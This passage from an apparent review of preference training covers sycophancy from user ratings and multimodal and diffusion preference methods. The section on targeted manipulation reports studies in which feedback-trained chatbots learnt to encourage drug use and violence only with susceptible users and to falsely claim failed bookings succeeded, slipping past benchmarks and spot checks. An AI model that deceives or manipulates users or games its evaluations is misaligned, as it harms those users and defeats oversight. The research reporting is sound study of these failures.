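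That is good evidence against blaming preference training for all sycophancy, but the percentages make the remaining effect look smaller than it is. One model, Tülu 3, went from agreeing with users' stated opinions 84.8% of the time to 92.0%, which means the share of answers that did not follow the user's opinion fell by nearly half, from 15.2% to 8.0%. The three models also learnt from fixed preference datasets, whereas the GPT-4o update had a reward based on its own users' ratings.

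### Behaviour aimed at susceptible users

A model may also learn to please different users in different ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the team kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the chatbot on them with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer rather than pairs of answers to compare.

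In a therapy-like setting, users wanted to do something harmful and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The remaining settings involved advice on risky choices and political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence, and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

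The team had designed every simulated user to reward such behaviour, which makes these results less surprising. In the more important experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, and the rest rated sensibly. The chatbot learnt to recognise the susceptible users from their background, even when the background didn't describe them as gullible, and to encourage harm only with them. It learnt to do this because any policy that treated both groups alike would lose reward with one of them.

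Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible and a model gives harmful answers to all of them and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none (0.98⁵⁰). When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

They also tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but it had side effects. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learnt to talk users out of travelling, which the filter didn't catch. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the plainly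 harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The team got similar increases in harmful behaviour with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments used no real people and models that are now old. They show that a feedback loop can produce targeted behaviour when some users reward harm, but they don't measure how often real users reward it.

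*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from real ratings. The study ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for conversations that might distort the user's beliefs or in which the user handed over a moral judgement or a personal decision. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, the ratings depended on whether the user had noticed it. People who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, while people who had acted on the chatbot's words, and often said they regretted it, gave far fewer.

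Ratings can therefore catch harm that the user recognises in time, but they can miss or even reward harm that the user doesn't recognise. The comparison has limits, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. Severe cases are also rare, with fewer than one in a thousand ordinary Claude conversations carrying a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

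### Raters who differ from other users

How strongly people favour agreement depends on who they are and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three public datasets of human preferences, using an automated grader to score how far each answer sided with the user. The figures below give the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

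| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | False or indefensible moral and interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to choose the more helpful answer | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the overall preference for agreement is mostly weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured agreement with moral and personal claims that didn't deserve it. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they hold the mistaken belief they are asking about. Users who press thumbs-up are almost always rating answers to their own prompts. However, the three datasets also contain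 different prompts and answers, so the table can't isolate the effect of who rated them.

People who rate a live product are also self-selected. Suppose half of all users want frank advice and half want reassurance, but 1% of the first group and 3% of the second rate answers. Three quarters of the ratings come from people who want reassurance. A company that knows which group each rater belongs to can give the first group's ratings three times the weight. It can't correct for differences it doesn't know about, or for people in either group who never rate anything.

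The mix of raters can change even if the users stay the same. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in Claude's rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible explanation they give is that models now make fewer plain mistakes, so fewer people submit ratings to report them, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the rated data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative panels of raters and a better balance of topics and claims. This advice is sensible given their comparison of datasets, but they analysed preferences and did not train a model on the rebalanced data.

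### Malicious feedback

Williams and colleagues list dishonest rating, where people try to change the model, among the reasons feedback can be wrong. They add that a model that adapts to individual users could learn harmful behaviour that appears only for one kind of user profile and that general tests are unlikely to find. Written feedback can be dishonest too, which is a risk for methods such as SDPO.

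When reactions are rare, a small group that reacts to everything can outweigh a much larger number of ordinary users. A company can limit how much any one account contributes, hold sudden bursts of similar ratings for review, and check each new checkpoint against labels from people it trusts. These measures take time, and a loop of a few hours leaves little of it. It is also unclear how well they would work against determined people, because the susceptible users in the simulations were easily led rather than hostile.

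### Privacy and consent

Sharma and colleagues explain that Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period and feedback data for longer, which is why they could use rated conversations to study a whole year. Someone who rates an answer because it contained a small error may therefore cause the whole conversation to be stored for longer, including an account of an illness or a divorce. The researchers removed images and worked from machine-written summaries of groups of conversations.

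Whether a company may also train on a rated conversation depends on its terms, the type of account and the user's settings. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down is weak evidence that the user has understood any of these. Consent is even harder to establish for implicit feedback, since a programmer who keeps a suggested line of code hasn't chosen to send feedback. Conversations about quarrels also describe other people, who haven't agreed to have those conversations used for training.

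Fast training also makes it harder for users to withdraw their data. A company can delete a stored conversation, but that doesn't undo the changes that training on it has already made to the model's weights. In a loop like Cursor's, which produces a new checkpoint about every five hours, the model may go through four or five checkpoints before a user changes their mind the next day.

### Defences, and how far anyone has tested them

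Real users also expose failures that fixed tests miss. GPT-4o's sycophancy got through OpenAI's automated tests, expert testers and a small A/B test, but became obvious within two days of general use. User feedback helped reveal the problem, though it had probably contributed to it. Cursor likewise watched how people's sessions changed and found that its Composer agent was avoiding risky edits. Engineers can have good reason to investigate an answer because of a user's reaction, even if that reaction would make a poor reward. Biased raters are also less of a problem when feedback is used this way, because one accurate complaint is enough to reveal a fault.

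A company that trains on users' reactions can add separate rewards for safety and helpfulness. Meta tested this with live users, and its chatbot still learnt to say goodbye to earn heart reactions, so separate rewards limit the damage only if they are strong enough and cover the right fault. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, which were designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. Choosing from more answers made little difference to the rate of such answers. The preference model therefore avoided the bias in the raw ratings but didn't correct the behaviour.

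A more precise remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its original rate. It is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers scored 0.5 more, the penalty is exactly 0.5. They have not trained a model with it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The penalty needs an automatic detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. It would also leave in place any sycophancy the model learnt before the preference stage, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy was learnt then.

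Replacing users with an automated judge can also produce sycophancy, through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. This produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on instructions that played those values down. The effect is small, even though the team had searched for values likely to cause it.

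Developers could measure outcomes later instead of relying on short-term ratings. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but it didn't say how it would measure it. Counting how many users come back would be a poor choice, because participants who talked to Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic model were more willing to return to it. Asking people a month later whether they regret following the advice would catch some mistakes, but not the false beliefs they still hold. Where possible, the measure should be something other than the user's opinion, such as whether the booking existed or the code still runs, though many personal conversations have no such test.

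The last defence is a release gate, a check that a model must pass before the public can use it. OpenAI promised to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes try new versions with volunteers first. Together these measures would probably have stopped the April update, since its testers had already sensed something was wrong. But OpenAI's account contains no evidence of how well these commitments work.

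A gate can stop only what its tests detect, so behaviour aimed at a small group of users can get through. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting a model's answers to the kinds of conversation it trained on, because these are most likely to contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

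## Why is preference learning harder when a model answers questions about images and video?

Users can approve of an answer about a picture because it is fluent and plausible, even when it doesn't match the picture, much as they sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. A multimodal understanding model trained on such judgements may learn which text people like without learning to use the image better. It may then produce visual hallucinations, describing objects that aren't in the picture or getting the number, colour or position of real ones wrong.

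### Preferences that don't depend on the picture

Suppose a photo shows three cars on an empty street, and a model gives two descriptions. Answer A is "Three cars stand on an empty street." Answer B is "Three cars stand on a sunny street while a woman walks past with her dog." An annotator who only glances at the photo may choose B because it is more vivid. A careful annotator chooses A because there is no woman in the photo.

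Even when the label is right, the model can learn the wrong behaviour. The DPO loss falls by the same amount whether the model has learned to use the image, to favour short answers or to avoid mentioning people. Either of the last two habits would also make it leave out a woman who really is crossing the street.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether this happens. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed. They compared the results on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers about pictures from 0 to 6. Training with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, and training without them did about as well or slightly better. This suggests that preference training taught Bunny little that depended on the picture, at least in a model this small. Bunny may still have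 used the images, since it had learnt to read them before this stage. Adding more preference pairs didn't help ordinary DPO.

The way researchers build a dataset can make the image unnecessary for choosing between answers. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) describes one dataset in which a single model wrote the rejected answers. A system that learns to recognise that model's style can pick the right answer without looking at the image.

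### Comparing two images instead of two answers

The mDPO method adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. If m is the original image, m′ a degraded version, x the question and y⁺ the preferred answer, the extra loss is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|m, x)/π₀(y⁺|m, x)] − β log[π(y⁺|m′, x)/π₀(y⁺|m′, x)] ).

The model can't reduce this loss by favoring a particular length or style, because the answer is the same for both images. If training changes the answer's probability by the same factor for both images, the difference is 0 and the loss stays at 0.69. Suppose the degraded image shows only one of the three cars, and training makes answer A eight times as likely with the full photo and half as likely with the degraded one. With β at 0.1, the paper's setting, the difference is 0.28 and the loss falls to 0.56.

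The degraded image is a random crop that seems to keep under 20% of the original, since Wang and colleagues describe it as lacking sufficient visual information. After Bunny was trained with these crops, 27.0% of its descriptions on another test, Object HalBench, named an object that wasn't in the image. The figure was 40.7% when unrelated photos replaced the crops, probably because an unrelated photo is too easy to tell apart from the original.

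A further term, called an anchor, penalises the model when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was before training. DPO alone doesn't prevent this, because it rewards only an increase in the preferred answer's likelihood relative to the rejected one's. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the DPO loss still falls.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Answers with a hallucination (AMBER) | Real objects mentioned (AMBER) |
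|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, before | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

A model can hallucinate less by saying less, and Bunny did mention fewer real objects after mDPO. That can't explain LLaVA's improvement, since LLaVA mentioned slightly more real objects after training. The image comparison contributed more than the anchor. Bunny's hallucination rate was 27.0% with both, 40.3% without the comparison and 34.3% without the anchor. Bunny improved most on questions with a false premise, such as one about the colour of a hat that nobody is wearing. Its score on these was 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO, though the benchmark has only about a dozen such questions.

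*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loss above is mathematically inexact. DPO's term Z cancels only when both answers have the same prompt. The image is part of the prompt, so changing the image changes Z. The loss therefore omits β log[Z(m, x)/Z(m′, x)], an unknown offset that varies between examples. The objection is correct, but mDPO's results show that an inexact loss can still be useful.

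Their own method puts both images in one prompt and tells the model which one to answer about. It then compares an answer that fits that image with an answer that fits the other. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z cancels again. Users normally send one image, so an additional term transfers what the model learns from two images to the single-image case.

Deng and colleagues also replace crudely degraded images with edited ones. An image-editing model changes one detail, such as adding a woman to the empty street, and leaves the rest alone, so the model being trained can't use style or background to reject the altered image. They made about 19,500 such examples and report the best overall results on five benchmarks. The edited images also improved other training methods, so at least part of the benefit comes from the data rather than the specific loss function.

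### Finding the error in a long answer

A single preference label doesn't show which part of a long description is wrong. Suppose one description gives the wrong time for a clock in the image, and another gives the right time but adds a chair that isn't there. Annotators may disagree about which is better, and training on either choice will make the chosen description's error more likely.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to correct the mistakes instead. In the street example, the annotator would delete only the woman and her dog from answer B. The original and corrected answers form a preference pair that differs only where the error was, so differences in style can't mislead the model. The team collected 1,400 of these pairs. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

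Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a short correction has little effect. RLHF-V gives corrected tokens five times the weight of the others and divides by the total weight so longer answers don't gain an advantage. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, this raises the corrected tokens' share of the weight from 6% to 25%.

The starting model was Muffin, which has 13 billion parameters. Training reduced the share of its descriptions that contained an invented object from 50.5% to 12.2% on Object HalBench. The figure for GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading multimodal model at the time, was 13.6%. Human checkers, who examined 146 answers to more varied questions, judged the model less favorably, and their results show what each part of the training contributed.

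| Training | Answers with object errors | Answers with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuning on an existing visual question-answering dataset | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| The same, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| The same, then corrections with extra weight | 21.9% | 55.5% |

Half of the overall improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the question-answering data, but the drop in object errors came entirely from the corrections. The extra weight made a difference of only about three answers. The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% applies to object errors, while the rate for errors of all types fell by about 26%. GPT-4V still did better on these questions, with a rate of 45.9%.

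After training on only 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as it did after training on 2,200 ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Corrections also reduced errors that come from expecting typical scenes, such as mentioning a person who isn't there because the picture shows a street. In four familiar settings, models hallucinated common objects more often than usual, by an average of 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 1.7 for RLHF-V, the model trained on corrections.

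Yu and colleagues also found that randomly cropping images during training, a common way to add variety, made hallucinations more frequent. A crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions, which trains the model to describe objects that aren't in the image. mDPO uses the same mismatch, but it labels the cropped image as the worse one.

### Missing frames and the order of events

A model that answers questions about a video usually receives a small sample of its frames. A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames. A model that takes 64 evenly spaced frames gets one about every 9.4 seconds, so a two-second event has about a 21% chance of appearing in any of them. With 16 frames, the chance is about 5%.

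An annotator who watches the whole video may prefer the answer that mentions a brief event. If the event happened between two of the frames the model received, the model had no evidence for it, and training on that preference rewards a lucky guess. Annotators could avoid this by judging answers from only those frames, but they would then miss the same events.

The order of video frames matters too. A frame of a hand holding a cup just above a table fits both "he picks up the cup" and "he puts down the cup", and only the neighbouring frames can show which is right. Sampling more frames helps but uses more memory. If each frame uses 200 tokens, 64 frames need 12,800 tokens and 128 frames need 25,600. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the frames quadruples the number of comparisons. DPO also has to process the video with both the preferred and the rejected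 answer.

Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, train a model on its own mistakes. They take videos, questions and correct answers from an existing dataset, hide 25–50% of each frame, shuffle the frames and ask the model the questions. The model has to rely on the question's wording and on general knowledge, and its wrong answers become the rejected halves of preference pairs. This yielded between 21,000 and 25,000 examples for each of three models. Nobody had to label new pairs, although GPT-4o-mini checked the open-ended answers and rewrote some of the long ones.

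Refined Regularized Preference Optimization (RRPO) then compares only the phrases that differ. If the correct answer says "picks up" and the rejected one says "puts down", the reward depends on those words alone. For two answers of 100 tokens that differ in two three-token phrases, 12 tokens enter the comparison instead of 200, which keeps the updates small. Used alone, this reward could teach the model to produce the right phrases without a complete sentence around them. RRPO therefore adds a KL penalty at every token of the preferred answer, to keep the model's predictions there close to the original ones. (The printed formula gives this penalty the wrong sign, but the text makes the purpose clear.)

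| Model and training | Hallucination (VideoHallucer) | Order and motion (TVBench) | General video (Video-MME) | Long video (MLVU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2, before | 23.1 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 46.4 |
| DPO | 22.1 | 45.7 | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| RRPO | 32.9 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 47.9 |
| LLaVA-Video, before | 50.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| DPO | 53.3 | 51.9 | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| RRPO | 55.7 | 51.9 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
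| LongVU, before | 39.2 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| DPO | 40.9 | 54.3 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| RRPO | 44.0 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 64.5 |

Higher scores are better in every column. RRPO improved resistance to hallucination by 5 to 10 points and most other scores by 1 to 3. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because each model's results use the way of damaging the video that worked best for it on these same four tests.

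In RRPO, the KL penalty helped more than the phrase-level reward. LongVU gained 2.5 points on average with both, 1.7 with the penalty alone and 0.6 with the reward alone. As with RLHF-V, exactly how the words were weighted mattered less than it might seem.

Shuffling frames without hiding anything brought VideoChat2 no average gain, possibly because the model made little use of frame order, so shuffling rarely changed its answers. Using more frames also helped little. When Sarkar and Etemad trained LLaVA-Video with 32 frames per video instead of 16, its TVBench score rose only from 51.9 to 52.2. Testing the trained model with 128 frames instead of 64 raised its score on long videos from 60.1 to 61.3 but lowered its scores on two short-video benchmarks.

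### MM-RLHF: 120,000 human comparisons

Human preference data about images and video is scarce and expensive to collect, as *MSRL* (2026) emphasises. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists 10,000 examples for LLaVA-RLHF and 16,000 for M-HalDetect, which labels individual clauses. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset of 120,000 pairs covering images, video and safety.

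The researchers selected about 30,000 questions from 10 million samples, and some 4,200 of those questions concerned video. They grouped the samples by image to keep the selection varied. Removing similar questions would have been a mistake, because "What is in this picture?" is a different question for every picture. They represented each video by its first frame, which gives only a rough idea of what happens in the video.

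Several large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each question. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked them and gave reasons. The annotators wrote a correct answer if all the answers were equally bad, or added errors to make a worse one if all were equally good. Any two answers with different ranks formed a preference pair.

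The team used the written reasons to train a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. The annotators' comments were too brief to be good examples, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions not to add new claims. On 170 pairs from the same dataset, a reward model without critiques chose correctly 75% of the time. Training on the original comments raised this to 79%, and training on the expanded ones raised it to 85%. When the reward model received human critiques during the test, it reached 93%, which is unsurprising because a comment from someone who has ranked the answers nearly reveals the ranking. Learning to write critiques didn't help on safety questions.

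The policy learns through a version of DPO that adjusts β for each pair. If δ is the gap between the two answers' rewards, then

β(δ) = β₀ · [1 + w(1 − e^(−kδ))].

With β₀ = 0.1, w = 0.5 and k = 0.5, β is 0.1 for a gap of 0, 0.12 for a gap of 1 and 0.14 for a gap of 4. Zhang and colleagues want clear pairs to have more influence because their labels are more reliable.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, have the opposite concern, that models learn too much from easy pairs and too little from hard ones. Yet their formula also gives the easier, clearer pairs a higher β. The two papers describe different stages of training. The strength of DPO's update is β · σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the log-ratio gap the model has already learnt for the pair. In DA-DPO, β effectively ranges from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest. At the start, when Δ is 0, the update is stronger for the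 easiest pairs (0.2) than for the hardest (0.1). Once Δ reaches 10, it is stronger for the hardest pairs (0.024) than for the easiest (0.007).

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 27 benchmarks. The table gives a selection of results for the largest, LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion parameters.

| What the benchmark measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, win rate (WildVision) | 15.2% | 37.2% |
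| Unsafe behaviour, lower is better (the team's own tests) | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 16.4% | 18.5% |
| Answer quality on hallucination questions, 0–6 (MMHalBench) | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| Answers with a hallucination, lower is better (MMHalBench) | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| General knowledge (MMStar) | 61.8% | 62.6% |
| Video questions without captions (Video-MME) | 58.3% | 58.3% |
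| High-resolution images (MME-RealWorld, English) | 48.4% | 47.0% |

Conversation and safety improved greatly, while several tests of perception and knowledge barely changed. GPT-4o judged the benchmarks that needed a judge, and it had also written some of the candidate answers and expanded the critiques, so part of the gain may reflect a style that GPT-4o scores highly. On MMHalBench, for example, the model's score rose a lot, but it hallucinated just as often. Style is less likely to explain the gain on OCRBench, because its questions have fixed answers. The training did not compare images as mDPO does, so repeating it without the images would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

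Earlier experiments with text showed that models benefit from training on their own fresh outputs. Zhang and colleagues found this benefit much harder to achieve with small multimodal models. They had a 7-billion-parameter model generate eight answers to each question, then ranked the answers with reward models. Training on these answers improved the model far less than training on human-labelled answers from stronger models. On difficult multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were sometimes wrong, so ranking them could not produce a good example.

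### Do the gains extend beyond hallucination tests?

When ordinary DPO is used to reduce hallucination, it often makes models worse at other tasks. Qiu and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after DPO on four hallucination benchmarks and four general ones, and found that the model hallucinated less but noticeably lost general ability. In the video results above, DPO also made LLaVA-Video more resistant to hallucination but reduced its scores on general and long video.

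Newer methods avoid much of this loss. Qiu and colleagues report that DA-DPO does better than ordinary DPO on both kinds of test. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026), which trains a model to prefer answers based on stronger visual evidence, also reports gains on both. *PEA-DPO* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores from 30.3 to 32.8 on MMStar and from 49.1 to 51.9 on AI2D, a test about scientific diagrams. On MMMU, which has university-level questions about images, the model's score fell from 32.1 to 30.8 on the validation set and from 35.3 to 33.4 on the test set. The paper calls the MMMU results comparable, but a fall on both sets looks more like a small real loss.

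So the gains extend beyond hallucination, most clearly to conversation and safety, but for knowledge and reasoning they are small and sometimes negative. How far they apply to current models is also uncertain. *PEA-DPO*, DA-DPO and mDPO all report results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from a model family that Yu and colleagues were already using for comparison in 2023. A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so it may learn less from pairs built around invented objects.

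## How are image and video generators trained on preferences?

Models that answer questions about pictures still produce text one token at a time, but most image and video generators use diffusion or flow matching. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to real images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens of steps. A flow-matching model, the kind behind most recent generators, works similarly but predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move from noise towards an image. DPO needs the probability of the finished picture, which neither kind of model gives directly. Finding it for a diffusion model would require adding up the probabilities of every path from noise that could have ended in that picture. A flow model follows only one path, but calculating the probability along it takes a lot of computation.

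### Diffusion-DPO: comparing denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO, from 2023, avoids the problem by measuring how well the model removes noise from each picture. A model that gives a picture a high probability should be good at recovering it from a noisy version, so a low denoising error can stand in for a high probability. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) summarises the derivation. Applying DPO directly would require the whole path from noise to image for both pictures. Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the DPO loss, and training on that bound needs only one randomly chosen step at a time. The denoising error then approximates the log-probability of that step.

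In each training step, the software takes a preferred image x⁺ and a rejected image x⁻ for the same prompt and adds noise to both. The policy and the reference model then predict the noise. If E is the policy's squared error and E₀ the reference model's, the loss has the compact form given in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025),

L = −log σ(−kΔ), where Δ = [E(x⁺) − E₀(x⁺)] − [E(x⁻) − E₀(x⁻)],

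and k combines β, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level.

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.50 on both images and k is 50. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the policy's error on the preferred image to 0.48 and raises it on the rejected one to 0.51, Δ is −0.03 and the loss falls to 0.20. But if training raises the error to 0.52 on the preferred image and 0.57 on the rejected one, Δ is −0.05 and the loss falls further, to 0.08, although the policy has become worse at denoising the preferred image. Ordinary DPO has the same weakness with text, which is why mDPO adds its anchor term.

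Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted the loss to flow models in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. If t runs from 0 for a clean video to 1 for pure noise, the noise error equals (1 − t)² times the velocity error, so an exact conversion multiplies β by (1 − t)². That leaves 81% of β at t = 0.1 but only 1% at t = 0.9. Since β sets how strongly the loss penalises drifting from the reference model, the policy could drift almost freely when the video was mostly noise, and the team saw reward hacking and visual artefacts. Keeping β constant made training more stable and improved appearance, motion and fidelity to the prompt.

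### Denoising as a sequence of actions

Diffusion-DPO can train on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas reinforcement learning lets the generator learn from scores on its own new outputs. But every update then needs fresh samples, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. Producing them takes especially large amounts of computation for a visual generator, because one picture can require dozens of passes through the network.

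To use reinforcement learning, researchers treat denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the model receives the prompt, the step number and the partly denoised picture, and its action is to produce a slightly cleaner picture. The reward comes only after the last step. With this setup, the algorithm needs the probability of each step, not of the whole picture.

Flow models are a poor fit for this, because the same starting noise always leads to the same picture and the model never tries an alternative along the way. In May 2025 two groups published similar solutions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, add fresh noise at every step. In Flow-GRPO, a step of length h takes the picture x to

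x − h·v − h·(σ²/2t)·n + σ√h·ε,

where v is the predicted velocity, n is the model's estimate of the noise still in the picture, ε is new random noise and σ controls its strength. The term h·v is the ordinary step. The term with n removes some of the old noise to make room for the new, so the overall distribution of pictures at each stage stays the same.

Each step now follows a bell curve, so its probability is easy to compute. In a one-pixel example, the new noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The old policy's curve was centred on 0, the noise moved the pixel to 0.5, and the updated policy's curve is centred on 0.1. The log of the probability ratio is (0.5² − 0.4²)/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.18, so the updated policy is about 1.2 times as likely to make the same move. GRPO uses these ratios as it does for tokens. Flow-GRPO generates 24 images per prompt, compares their rewards and applies each image's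 relative score to all of its steps.

With too little noise, Flow-GRPO's images hardly differed from one another and the reward rose slowly. Too much noise made the images so poor that they received no reward, and training failed.

Liu and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training by generating training images in 10 steps, although the finished model still uses 40. A group of 24 images then takes 240 passes through the network instead of 960. The 10-step images have shifted colours and blurred details, but GRPO depends only on which images are better than the others. Training became more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on 24 A800 GPUs.

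| What the test measures | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, colours, counts and positions (GenEval) | 63% | 95% |
| The same, with types of object not used in training | 64% | 90% |
| Drawing five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |
| Accuracy of written text in the image | 59% | 92% |
| Predicted human preference (PickScore) | 21.72 | 23.31 |

The training prompts for the GenEval result came from the benchmark's templates, so the rise to 95% partly reflects training on the same kind of task. The results for new objects and larger counts are better evidence that the model learnt something general. Only the PickScore result involves preferences, since PickScore is a reward model trained on people's choices between images. The other rewards come from software that detects objects or reads text.

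DanceGRPO applies nearly the same method to both diffusion and flow models. It trains on a random 60% of the denoising steps to save computation, and it starts all images in a group from the same noise. Xue and colleagues used more than 10,000 prompts, and they describe earlier policy-gradient methods such as DDPO as unstable beyond about 100 prompts. The table compares methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained separately on HPS, which predicts human preference, and on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

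| Method | HPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO, online version | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

ReFL backpropagates the reward model's gradient into the generator, and it did nearly as well as DanceGRPO. But it can't use a reward without a gradient, such as an object count, and it needs a lot of memory for video. DPO's tiny gains are probably due more to this implementation than to DPO in general. In Flow-GRPO's comparison, online DPO came second and kept improving during training.

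### Working out which steps helped

Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same credit, although the early steps mostly determine the layout and the late ones the details. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO, and many of them are about assigning credit more precisely.

Because a flow model can predict the finished image at any step, DenseGRPO scores successive predictions and rewards each step by the change in score. If four consecutive predictions score 0.20, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.50, the steps between them receive +0.30, +0.05 and −0.05. However, early predictions are blurry, and a reward model trained on finished images may score them inaccurately.

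Branching methods avoid scoring unfinished pictures. TreeGRPO lets several images share their first steps and then split, so any difference in their final rewards must come from what happened after the split. Sharing steps also saves computation, and according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times as fast at the same quality. BranchGRPO, which can split at any step, improved alignment by 16% over DanceGRPO in 55% less training time, and a hybrid version ran 4.7 times as fast. G²RPO goes furthest in isolating a step, by adding noise at one random step and keeping the rest deterministic. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) does without this added noise and keeps the ordinary deterministic sampler.

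These gains can't be used to rank the methods. The survey reports that DenseGRPO raised GenEval from 0.71 with Flow-GRPO to 0.74, yet Flow-GRPO's own paper reports 0.95, so the two Flow-GRPO scores must come from different settings. The reductions in computation are more useful, particularly for video.

### What video adds

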